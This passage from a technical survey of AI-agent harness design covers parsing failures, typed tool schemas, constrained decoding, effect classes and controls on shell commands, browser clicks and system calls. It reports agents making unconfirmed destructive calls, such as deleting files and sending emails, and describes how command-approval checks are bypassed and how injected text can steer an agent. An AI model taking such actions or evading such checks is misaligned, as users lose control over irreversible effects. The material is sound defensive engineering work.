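The simplest way to handle output the parser can't read is to stop. The agent documentation from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle games, describes reference code that expects exactly one action name, such as ACTION3. If the model adds a comment, the program raises an error and the game ends. This prevents the program from running a wrong action, but one extra word can waste an entire session.

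Asking the model again usually uses fewer resources. KodeAgent allows up to three parsing attempts. If 5 percent of replies were malformed and attempts were independent, all three would fail in 0.0125 percent of cases, or one in 8,000. But attempts are rarely independent. Kimi K2's developers explained that wrongly formatted identifiers earlier in a conversation could lead the model to write more of them, so leaving a failed attempt in the prompt may make another more likely.

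A specific error message gives the model a better chance of correcting its action. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that tries to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently changes every match. Their own harness rejects an edit that matches more than one place and returns feedback that helps the model specify which match to change.

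In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions, Joshi (2026) recommends limiting the number of retries and showing each one to the user. A retry is safe only if the failed reply has had no effect. Suppose the office agent's reply contains a complete call to `send_email` and then breaks off in the middle of a deletion call. If the harness has already sent the email, asking again could send it twice. Joshi therefore lets only calls that read information start before the reply is complete.

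A lenient harness repairs malformed calls itself. Joshi allows this only when the call can be interpreted in exactly one way and the repair doesn't change its meaning. For example, if the office agent writes `{"path": "q3-copy.pdf"` without the closing brace, the harness can add it. But for replies that hit the length limit, Pi's rule of running none of their calls is safer.

Choosing the most similar valid option is much riskier. The software for *HobbyLM* (2026), a family of small models, replaces a predicted tool name with the closest valid one. Suppose the office harness did the same with file names, and the agent asked to delete `q3-copy-final.pdf`, which does not exist. Removing five characters gives `q3-final.pdf`, the corrected table, while removing six gives `q3-copy.pdf`. The harness would choose the name that needs fewer changes and delete the corrected table.

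A default action can distort research data even when it does no other harm. The code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a simulation of group behaviour, can try up to ten times to get a readable answer and, if none comes, record the choice "GREEN". An analyst who counted the choices without reading the error notes would mistake software failures for decisions. This did not affect the main experiments, because the model they used produced no such failures.

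ARC Prize suggests several fallbacks for its games when a response can't be parsed. The builder can extract the first word that looks like an action, choose a random valid action or repeat the previous one. The documentation also advises logging the bad response. An error would end the session, while a wrong guess affects only the game, as with random moves in blackjack. Extra moves do lower the score in *ARC-AGI-3*, however.

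The same fallbacks would be dangerous in the office. If the agent wrote "I should not use delete_file yet; list_files comes first", a parser that took the first action name would select delete_file. Choosing a random valid action could delete any file, and repeating the previous action could send the finance team the same email twice.

A guess makes sense only if its expected cost is lower than the cost of asking again:

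q × L < c

Here q is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the time lost to a wrong action, and c is the time another request takes. If recreating the corrected table would take eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, and asking again takes ten seconds, the harness should guess only if its guesses are wrong less than once in 2,880 times. There is no basis for expecting that accuracy when the harness has just failed to parse the model's text.

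### Refusing instead of guessing

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, states the contrary rule that a system must refuse an unsupported request and never turn it into a similar action. The rule comes from a system that answered sales questions from a company database. A language model helped users formulate a question, then a separate component without any generative model compared it with the supported questions and returned either an exact match or an explicit failure. Wu extends this to agents by allowing a model to influence which action the system proposes, but not which action it executes.

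Under this rule, the request to delete `q3-copy-final.pdf` fails because no such file exists. Wu recommends that a refusal include what the system can do, so the harness could list the three files in the folder in its error message. The model can then make a new request, which goes through the same checks. The rule allows the harness to add a missing brace as long as this leaves only one possible call.

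Under this rule, the harness will refuse some requests that any human reader would have understood. Wu accepts this where errors do more harm than refusals, and advises against the design for work such as brainstorming, where refusals do more harm. The evidence for the rule is limited. The database system was in use for about two years, but Wu publishes no accuracy figures for it, has not built a version that takes actions, and offers the extension to agents as a hypothesis. The main argument for refusing destructive actions is that a refused deletion only requires another request, while a mistaken one can destroy the only copy of a file. Refusal also doesn't prevent well-formed mistakes. If the model writes `q3-final.pdf` instead of `q3-copy.pdf`, the parser will accept the call, and only a permission rule can stop it.

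## Offering typed tools in place of free text

Many of the failures described so far come from text that only loosely fits the expected format. A typed tool leaves less room for them, because its declaration fixes in advance what counts as a valid call. For the office agent's email function, the declaration might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a message from the user's account.",
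  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"enum": ["finance@example.com", "it@example.com"]},
      "subject": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Under this schema, the recipient must be one of two addresses, the subject can have at most 80 characters, and the body can be any text. A call with a missing or extra argument is invalid. The harness can therefore reject an email to `board@example.com` without interpreting anything, much as a compiler for a typed language rejects a number where the program needs text. The schema specifies Dom(f) in the earlier definition of a tool call as a function f with arguments from Dom(f).

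The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, follows the same pattern. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP tool as a name, a description, an input schema and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour.

### Constrained decoding

A harness that checks a call only after the model has finished writing still has to decide what to do with an invalid one. Constrained decoding prevents invalid calls during writing. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid call. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

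P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) / Z_t if token s_t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* places this method between leaving the model its full vocabulary and replacing tokens with another kind of action.

The rescaling can change what the agent does. Suppose the office agent is filling in the recipient, and the model gives "finance" a probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.4. Both can begin a permitted address, so the software removes neither. After "finance", however, 90 percent of the probability is on `finance-archive@example.com`, which the schema forbids. The software blocks that continuation, so `finance@example.com` receives 60 percent of the emails. If the software compared complete addresses instead, the finance team would have a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 against 0.4 for the IT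 team, and would receive only 13 percent of the emails. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls the token-by-token method myopic for this reason. Sampling exactly from the complete valid outputs is intractable, so researchers use approximations.

### When the list leaves out "none"

A more serious problem arises when the right response is to do nothing. Suppose the user writes "Thanks, that's everything." The model gives a probability of 0.15 to looking up the folder with `list_files`, 0.05 to `send_email` and 0.80 to calling no tool. If the software allows only the names of tools, then Z = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and the new probabilities are

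0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 for `list_files` and 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 for `send_email`.

The agent now always calls a tool, and it responds to one in four "thanks" messages by sending an email. Adding "none" to the list of tools restores the original probabilities. *Natural Language Tools* similarly lets a model decline every tool through its YES/NO list.

But this works only if the model would decline with that exact word. Suppose "none" accounts for 0.10 of the 0.80, and sentences such as "You're welcome" for the other 0.70. The allowed options then total 0.30. After rescaling, `list_files` has 0.50, "none" 0.33 and `send_email` 0.17, so the agent calls a tool two times out of three even though "none" is an option.

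Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether models decline less often under such a restriction when "None" stays on the list. The experiment used 200 user requests, each with two different lists of ten tools. One list contained a suitable tool and the other did not, so that "None" was the correct answer. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean. They either wrote freely for up to 256 tokens, had to stop after one line, or had to choose from the ten names and "None" on one line. With five repetitions, this made

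3 models × 2 languages × 3 conditions × 5 repetitions × 400 items = 36,000 requests.

Compared with free writing, the restricted choice significantly reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, and significantly increased them in none. The largest drop, from 65.0 to 35.5 percent, was for the smallest model in English. When a request had a right tool, the models chose it more often in all six combinations. The restriction therefore made the models more likely to call a tool, whether or not the request needed one. In an exploratory analysis, the harm began to grow once the forbidden tokens held about 48 percent of the model's probability. In the "You're welcome" example they hold 70 percent.

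A before-and-after test can miss this. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit reduced correct refusals by 20.0 percentage points and the list of options raised them by 19.5, so the total hardly changed. Across the experiment, the list turned 698 failed refusals into correct ones, mostly by making answers readable, since 545 of them had contained no readable answer before. Larger models may decline more reliably than these small ones, but the rescaling works the same way at any size.

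A schema can also make calling a tool impossible. Lee cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a JSON constraint stopped every open-weight model they tested from calling tools, because it forbade the bracket that opens a tool call in the models' usual format. A builder should therefore test that the agent can still both call a tool and decline to call one. Starting the constraint late can preserve both options. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes freely until a trigger token and only the final answer has to follow a schema. In the office, the trigger could be the start of a tool call, so the schema would restrict the arguments but not the decision to call.

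### Do strict formats make models worse?

Published evidence on this question looks contradictory. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models they tested did worse on average at mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles when they had to use a format. Asking for the format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

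Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format, although the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Letting a model answer freely first and then convert its answer recovered most of the losses in open-weight models. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it requires a second request.

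Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about constrained decoding. They tested eleven open models, and when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names. When software limited the answer to exactly four letters, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B rose from 62.9 to 68.7 percent. They also give a proof. If Y* is the right answer and has T tokens, its probability under the constraint is

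P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

because no Z is greater than 1, and dividing by a number between 0 and 1 cannot make the result smaller.

Both findings can hold because the two papers mostly measure different things. The larger loss in *The Format Tax* comes from asking for a format in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues use the same prompt on both sides of their comparison, so this loss cancels out. The proof seems to rule out the remaining 1.6-point loss, which comes from enforcement, but two differences in method could explain it. First, the proof assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same, but in *The Format Tax* the model often reasoned inside the structured answer, where the constraint could affect its reasoning. Second, Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers they found in malformed output, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software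 could not extract it. The second scoring rule fits agents better, because a harness cannot safely run a call that it cannot parse.

The proof also requires the right answer to be among the allowed ones. A list without "none" fails this condition when the agent should do nothing, and the probability of correctly doing nothing falls from 0.80 to 0. If the list includes "none", the proof holds for that word, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.33 in the "You're welcome" example. The total probability of declining, in any wording, still falls from 0.80 to 0.33. This would explain how correct refusals could become rarer in the Qwen3 experiment without contradicting the proof. *The Format Tax* excludes function calling from its conclusions, so neither the losses it reports nor its reassuring results for closed models apply directly to an agent's tools.

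### Valid calls to the wrong function

Even a perfectly enforced schema prevents only some errors. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 tasks, each with two to four candidate functions, and varied how many tokens of reasoning the model could write before calling a function. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of all tasks.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Valid but wrong function | Wrong arguments | Invented function | No readable call |
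|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 1.5 |

Without reasoning, the model chose an available but wrong function in 30.5 percent of tasks. A schema would have prevented the errors in the last two columns, which make up 6 percent of tasks, and perhaps a few of the wrong arguments. Brief reasoning prevented many more errors, because the model used it to settle on a function. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model often switched to another function or to one that didn't exist.

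Qi also restricted a larger, 7-billion-parameter model to valid function names. The model scored 63.5 percent this way, and 83.0 percent with a short template that made it write down the function and its main arguments before the call. Both models are old and small. Current frontier models probably choose the wrong function less often, but a schema cannot catch the error when they do.

### What a type leaves open

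A schema, like a parser, accepts a call to delete the wrong file as long as the call is well formed. It can't check whether the call is wise, because that depends on what the files contain and what the user wants, and the type of a file path includes neither.

Several reasonable calls can also add up to a bad result. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

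Free-text arguments are the largest gap in typed tools. The body of an email has the type "string", which covers both "I removed one duplicate file" and "Please pay the attached invoice today". The second message could cost the company money, but only once someone in finance reads it and acts on it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar case, in which a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer cannot reverse what the supplier has already done.

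A builder can narrow this gap by replacing `send_email` with a function such as `send_deletion_report`, which accepts a list of deleted files and writes the message from a template. The agent then cannot ask anybody for a payment, but it also cannot warn the finance team that a table looks wrong, so this remedy suits only routine messages.

### Declaring what a tool does

A schema can also describe a tool's effects. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool belongs to one of four classes.

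| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
| READ | Looks at something without changing it | List emails | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| WRITE | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
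| DESTRUCTIVE | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

Sending an email is DESTRUCTIVE because its recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but sending an email is not. A third declaration, the footprint, lists the resources a tool reads and writes. For `delete_file`, this would be the file at the given path.

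With these declarations, a program, the verifier, can check a trace without a human or a second model judging it. The verifier replays the recorded calls in a fresh copy of the simulated world. It checks that the user confirmed every DESTRUCTIVE call, that the agent did not repeat any non-idempotent change, and that the agent read each resource before changing it. The office agent from the first example would fail the first check twice, because it deleted `q3-copy.pdf` and emailed the finance team without proposing either. If a careless user had confirmed the deletion of `q3-final.pdf`, it would have passed all three checks.

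Teaching the rules to a model worked only for tools it had seen in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed DESTRUCTIVE calls in 498 office tasks. After training on EffectWorld, it made none. In the online shop, whose tools were absent from its training, the untrained model made 7 such calls in 547 tasks, while trained versions made between 24 and 37. The trained versions had learned to ask before using particular tools, because the schema they saw during training did not mention effects. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names reduced the number only from 24 to 19. This is a good reason to have the harness check effect classes instead of relying on the model's training. A later section turns these classes into permission rules.

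### Reversibility and MCP's annotations

In MCP, a tool's annotations can mark it as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning that it reaches external systems. Under the standard, a tool without annotations counts as destructive, and client programs should not rely on annotations from servers they don't trust. Few programs use annotations to decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao and colleagues examined the default settings of 41 open-source programs and toolkits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect when the agent called it.

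The annotations are also coarse. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 MCP tools and found that many carry annotations, but the vocabulary cannot fully express what a program must know to recover from a failed or repeated call. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes based on whether the person or agent responsible can undo a call. The table adds examples from the office and their EffectWorld classes.

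| Class | Recovery | Office example | EffectWorld class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | List a folder | READ |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Move a file to a recycle bin the agent can open | WRITE |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Pay for a meeting room with a fixed cancellation fee | DESTRUCTIVE |
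| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Delete a file that only the IT team can restore | DESTRUCTIVE |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Email a customer | DESTRUCTIVE |

EffectWorld treats the last three examples alike, but a company might let an agent book rooms within a budget and forbid it to email customers. An action's class also depends on the circumstances. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work.

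For 118 of 481 tools, the draft label differed from the class that MCP's annotations imply. The annotations implied a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. No annotation can express "compensable", so all 13 tools with that label are among the 118. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

It isn't clear which side is right in these cases. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with the help of AI, and when one of them reviewed 148 labels, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were higher than the draft, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change. The comparison shows that annotations lose some distinctions, but not how often they are wrong.

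Any declaration can also be false. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns that a tool's description may not match its code, and recommends that developers disclose side effects, that client programs check tools before offering them to a model, and that marketplaces reject tools with clear mismatches. If `list_files` also uploaded the file names to another company, the harness would allow every upload because the tool is labeled READ.

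### Separate symbols for actions

Typed calls are still text. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents that mark each kind of action with its own special tokens, but the content between those tokens is still text that software has to interpret. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving actions their own output symbols outside the model's vocabulary.

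The last layer of a language model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary V. Yue and colleagues extend this layer with a set E of action symbols, so the action space becomes

A = V ∪ E

Some of these symbols switch the model from writing text to an external environment, such as a calculator. There, the model can choose only from that environment's symbols. In a sorting task, for example, the model chooses the symbol for "compare" and then the symbols for items A and B. The environment reports in plain text which item is smaller, and the model returns to writing. This needs no parser, because each symbol identifies an action. Each new symbol starts with roughly the same probability as the word that describes it, so the model does not have to learn its meaning from scratch.

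The method did well in Countdown, a number game where the model uses a calculator to reach a target from given numbers. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 84.25 percent of the problems when trained with separate symbols, compared with 55.15 percent after the same kind of training without them and 66.70 percent with the best alternative. In plain arithmetic, however, the model with separate symbols scored 78.10 percent, below the 80.30 percent of a text-based version.

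In the office, separate symbols would solve one of the parser's security problems. A document line that begins with "Action: delete_file" could never run as a command, even if the model quoted it, because no text can produce the symbol for deletion. The document could still lead the model to choose that symbol.

The problem of the missing "none" would also return, because once the model entered an environment for deleting files, it would have to pick a file unless the builder had added a symbol for cancelling. The body of an email would still be text, and its effect on the reader would still be uncertain. So far, Yue and colleagues have tested the method only on calculator and sorting tasks with small models. The method also requires changing and retraining the model's output layer, which builders cannot do with a model they can reach only through a commercial interface.

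## Making shell commands, program code and mouse clicks checkable

A schema can define a tool's arguments precisely and still show almost nothing about what the tool will do. `run_shell(text)` passes text to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and `click(x, y)` clicks a point on the screen. Both tools have typed arguments, but the type "string" covers both `ls reports`, which lists the folder's contents, and `rm -r reports`, which deletes the folder. Similarly, the two whole numbers passed to `click` can stand for any button on any website.

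Suppose the office agent works in a webmail page and calls `click(246, 1023)`. Depending on the page and the window size, the click could open a message, delete it or send a reply. The harness therefore can't enforce a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" by inspecting clicks. Security researchers call this a semantic gap, because people state rules at one level and software can enforce them only at another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE*, a system for confining browser agents, that the gap is smaller in older systems. An Android app, for example, requests services through an interface at which people can write meaningful rules.

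### Why builders use them anyway

An open-ended tool saves work because a single shell tool lets the agent use every program installed on the computer. The number of tools varies widely among the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied. Mini-SWE-Agent has one, which runs commands in Bash, a widely used shell. Pi has seven and offers four by default, OpenCode has 17, and Claude Code has 43. More tools don't obviously make an agent more capable. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of much larger systems, although the figures come from different models and dates.

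The main benefit of Claude Code's 43 tools is the information they give the harness. Each tool's definition specifies how to validate its input, what permission it needs, whether it can safely run alongside others and how to display it to the user. Claude Code instructs the model to prefer a dedicated tool to the shell because this makes the work easier for the user to review. The model can still use the shell when no dedicated tool fits, so the dedicated tools make common actions easier to check without shrinking the action space.

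### Program code as the action

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proposed that an agent act in its environment only through Python code. In this method, CodeAct, the model writes a program, and the harness runs it and returns the output or the error message. Training data contains a lot of code but little text in any particular tool-call format. A program can also store a result, repeat a step for every item in a list and pass one tool's output to the next, all in one action.

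"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models on 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools, with actions written as code, plain text or JSON. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with code, 53.7 percent with plain text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. On tasks that required only one call, code had a smaller advantage and was the best format for 8 of the 17 models.

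*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* repeated the comparison between code and JSON in August 2026 with 14 newer models. In the code version, each tool was a typed Python function, and the model wrote a script that called the functions it needed. On 309 tasks, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. But code averaged lower across all 14, at 77.0 percent compared with 78.6 percent for JSON, because three OpenAI models did far worse with code. Those three wrote line breaks as literal characters, so any script longer than one line failed. The other 11 averaged 82.3 percent with code and 78.0 percent with JSON.

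Two smaller tests used longer tasks. The first had 52 tasks, each needing a chain of 2 to 20 calls, and the second had 32 tasks, each needing 7 to 48 independent calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models completed correctly, with JSON first and code second.

| Model | Main test | Chained calls | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 / 85.8 | 88.5 / 73.1 | 100 / 100 |
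| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 / 86.1 | 80.8 / 96.2 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 / 62.1 | 98.1 / 40.4 | 96.9 / 90.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 / 76.1 | 92.3 / 92.3 | 71.9 / 96.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 / 82.8 | 96.2 / 90.4 | 96.9 / 100 |

On chained calls, code did better for six models and worse for seven, with one tie. Its lead grew to 18.8 percentage points on chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten tasks had more than 12. The functions also only returned their own arguments, so the model had to calculate every intermediate result itself. In one task, it worked out a circle's circumference in the script and passed that number to the next function. The test therefore provides little evidence about a script like the office agent's, which has to read the checksums to know which files to delete.

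With parallel calls, most models made every required call in either JSON or code. Claude Sonnet 5 started to omit JSON calls only when a task needed more than 70. It failed every task that needed 100 calls in JSON, but made all 100 in code. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 in JSON too. Above about 26 calls, code used fewer tokens than JSON (3,535 against 5,097 at 48 calls). For the office agent's 42 deletions, a script would use fewer tokens but probably be no more accurate.

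With current models, then, accuracy is not a strong reason to avoid code or insist on it, so the builder can decide based on how easy the actions are to check. A script remains checkable if it acts only through typed functions. The builder can make `delete_file` pass each call back to the harness, which checks a deletion inside a script as it would an ordinary tool call. But Python also has its own commands for deleting files, and a script that uses them bypasses the check. The builder has to block those commands with a sandbox or choose a language whose types limit what a program can do, an option that a later section describes.

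### Parsing the command and allowing a pattern

One way to check a shell command is to parse it before it runs. OpenCode's parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which shows where each command begins and which words are its arguments. For example, the tree for `git commit -m "Add Q3 report" && git push` contains two commands. The first records a change on the user's computer, and the second uploads it to a server.

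If the user approves a `git commit` command and selects "always allow", OpenCode has to determine which later commands to allow. Allowing only the exact text would be useless because the next commit will have a different message, but allowing everything that begins with `git` would include `git push`, which uploads the commits. OpenCode uses a table of about 130 command prefixes that gives the number of words needed to identify an action. The number for `git` is two, so approval covers `git commit` with any further text, but not `git push`. The number for `npm run`, which starts a script from a software project, is three.

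A prefix works well when a command's opening words determine its effect, but not for deletion, where the effect depends on the last word. If the table gave `rm` a prefix of one word, a user who chose "always allow" for `q3-copy.pdf` would also permit the deletion of `q3-final.pdf`. OpenCode extracts file paths from such commands and asks before touching anything outside the project folder, but this check doesn't distinguish between two files in the same folder. By default, it also allows most actions inside the project without asking.

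Codex uses prefixes too, but people write the rules themselves and choose "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden" for each one. A rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Codex tests these examples when it loads the rule, so they can catch a rule for `git status` that accidentally matches `git push`.

The checker and the shell read the text separately and can disagree, which has led to many security advisories. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 about bypassed command approvals between July 2025 and October 2026. Joshi would let a command run without asking for approval only if the checker reads it exactly as the shell will, but reports building a harness that does not yet meet this standard.

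### Compiling the command into a plan

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It translates the text once, checks the translation, and runs it instead of passing the original text to a shell. To make this possible, ShellPlan accepts only a restricted part of Bash.

Take the command `cat notes.txt | wc -l`, which counts the lines in a file. ShellPlan compiles it into a plan with two linked commands, each of the form

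c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

where A contains any settings for the command, w₀ is the program's name and w₁ to wₙ are its arguments. R lists the files that take the place of the command's normal input and output. In the first command, w₀ is `cat` and w₁ is `notes.txt`. In the second, w₀ is `wc` and w₁ is `-l`. A and R are empty in both.

ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan. The permission rules must allow the program, and a specification lists the options and number of arguments that ShellPlan accepts for each of 20 common utilities. If the rules are read-only, a command may redirect its output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. ShellPlan checks the arguments of each approved program again just before starting it, because a pattern such as `*.pdf` turns into file names only at that point. It then starts the program directly through the operating system. ShellPlan refers any command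 it can't compile or approve to the user.

Li proves two theorems about this design. The first is that no part of the text reaches a shell, and that ShellPlan starts only commands from the checked plan and a few fixed, read-only probes that it uses for its own checks. The second is that, apart from a few listed exceptions, a plan containing only the specified utilities cannot start other programs or write files that the rules do not permit.

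The second theorem assumes that the programs and settings outside the project folder are trustworthy, though the attacker may control the files inside it and the text that the agent reads. It also assumes that each utility behaves as its specification states. Li tested part of this second assumption on 1,213 options and found no case in which a utility differed from its specification on whether an option takes the next word as its value.

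The guarantee does not cover confidentiality, so an approved command could still read a file of salaries. It also excludes programs without a specification, such as `pytest`, which runs a project's own code.

To measure how much ShellPlan interferes with legitimate work, Li gave ten models ten harmless tasks each. Nobody was available to approve commands, so when ShellPlan refused one, the model had to find another way. The models completed 74 of the 100 tasks, compared with 93 without any guard. Six frontier models completed 56 of 60, down from 60, while four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33. In four of the ten tasks, Li deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and those tasks account for 15 of the 19 fewer completions. The frontier models completed the other six tasks every time.

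In return, none of the 90 attack runs succeeded, whereas 62 did without a guard. Li also tested a language model to judge each command. It was less restrictive, with 87 harmless tasks completed, but it let 6 attacks succeed. Its checks took about six seconds per task, while ShellPlan's took about a thousandth of a second.

ShellPlan's usefulness depends heavily on how an agent writes its commands. In recorded sessions on SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In sessions from the harness OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because every command began with `cd`, an instruction to change the current folder that ShellPlan does not support. Mini-SWE-Agent starts a new shell for each command, so its model also has to include `cd` in its commands, and ShellPlan would often refuse them for the same reason. Two missing features, `cd` and a utility that numbers lines, caused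 198 of the 221 refusals of read-only steps. Li suggests adding both.

### Judging web requests instead of clicks

A click has no text to parse, so CELLMATE checks the HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a website's server. Meng and colleagues reason that any click that changes something on the website must lead to such a request. Rules about clicks would be hard to write, because an agent can reach the same page through many sequences of clicks.

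A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each type of request a meaning by assigning it a named action. The table shows part of the sitemap for Amazon, with an example rule for each action.

| Request from the browser | Named action | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| Submit a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| Submit the order at checkout | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

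The sitemap maps text to actions, but the browser writes the text, not the model. That text lacks some of the information a rule needs. For example, the total for PlaceOrder appears only on the checkout page, so CELLMATE reads it there and stores it until the agent submits the order. The stored total could be out of date if the agent has just changed a quantity. The prototype reduces this risk by slowing down the agent's instructions when they come in quick succession. Two $49 orders would each pass a $50 limit, so a rule can also limit the number of orders.

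Developers or administrators write the available rules in advance. Before the agent reads any webpage that might contain an attacker's instructions, a language model selects the rules that the user's task requires, and the user confirms the selection. On 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, each of three models chose exactly the right rules more than 94 percent of the time in every category. Filling in values such as a spending limit was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that needed such values, the models got both the rules and the values right 81 to 97 percent of the time. Users should therefore check the values closely before confirming.

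To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals on GitLab, a website for software projects, as if the attacker had full control of the agent. The goals included deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The active rules allowed the agent only to read and write issues, which are posts about problems in a project, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. This confirms that CELLMATE can enforce its rules, but it doesn't show how often real attacks would need a forbidden action, because the test included only attacks that needed one. The checks increased the time for a series of page visits from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds (7 to 15 percent), depending on the size of the sitemap.

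An agent can still misuse an action that the rules permit, for example by posting a harmful comment on an issue, because the text of a comment is as open as the body of an email. CELLMATE is also incomplete as a reference monitor because it does not cover WebSockets, lasting connections that many websites use to send live updates. It does not check them because their messages often have formats specific to one application. The prototype is a browser extension and works reliably only if no other extension interferes with the requests.

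The sitemap is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Meng and colleagues built theirs for GitLab by hand, with 51 actions, and somebody has to update a sitemap whenever the website changes. If an entry is missing or wrong, the agent is no better protected than without CELLMATE.

### Operating-system sandboxes

Shell commands and scripts act through the operating system. To delete a file or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox can check that request whatever text produced it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) contrasts sandboxes with guards, which check the agent's proposed call before it runs. A later section covers how to combine the two.

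*SideKernel* (2026) distinguishes sandboxes that share the computer's kernel from virtual machines, which run their own. Codex and Gemini CLI can confine commands on Linux, macOS and Windows with sandboxes that share the kernel. Claude Code has a sandbox that the user must turn on, and OpenCode and Pi have none built in. According to Pi's documentation, people could easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run them without any sandbox.

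System calls also have a semantic gap, because a request to delete `q3-copy.pdf` doesn't include whether the file is a duplicate or whether the user wanted it deleted. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, uses a table to assign permissions to each system call. The table has to be thorough because Linux has pairs of calls that do almost the same thing, such as `open` and `openat`, and a single call can require different permissions depending on its arguments.

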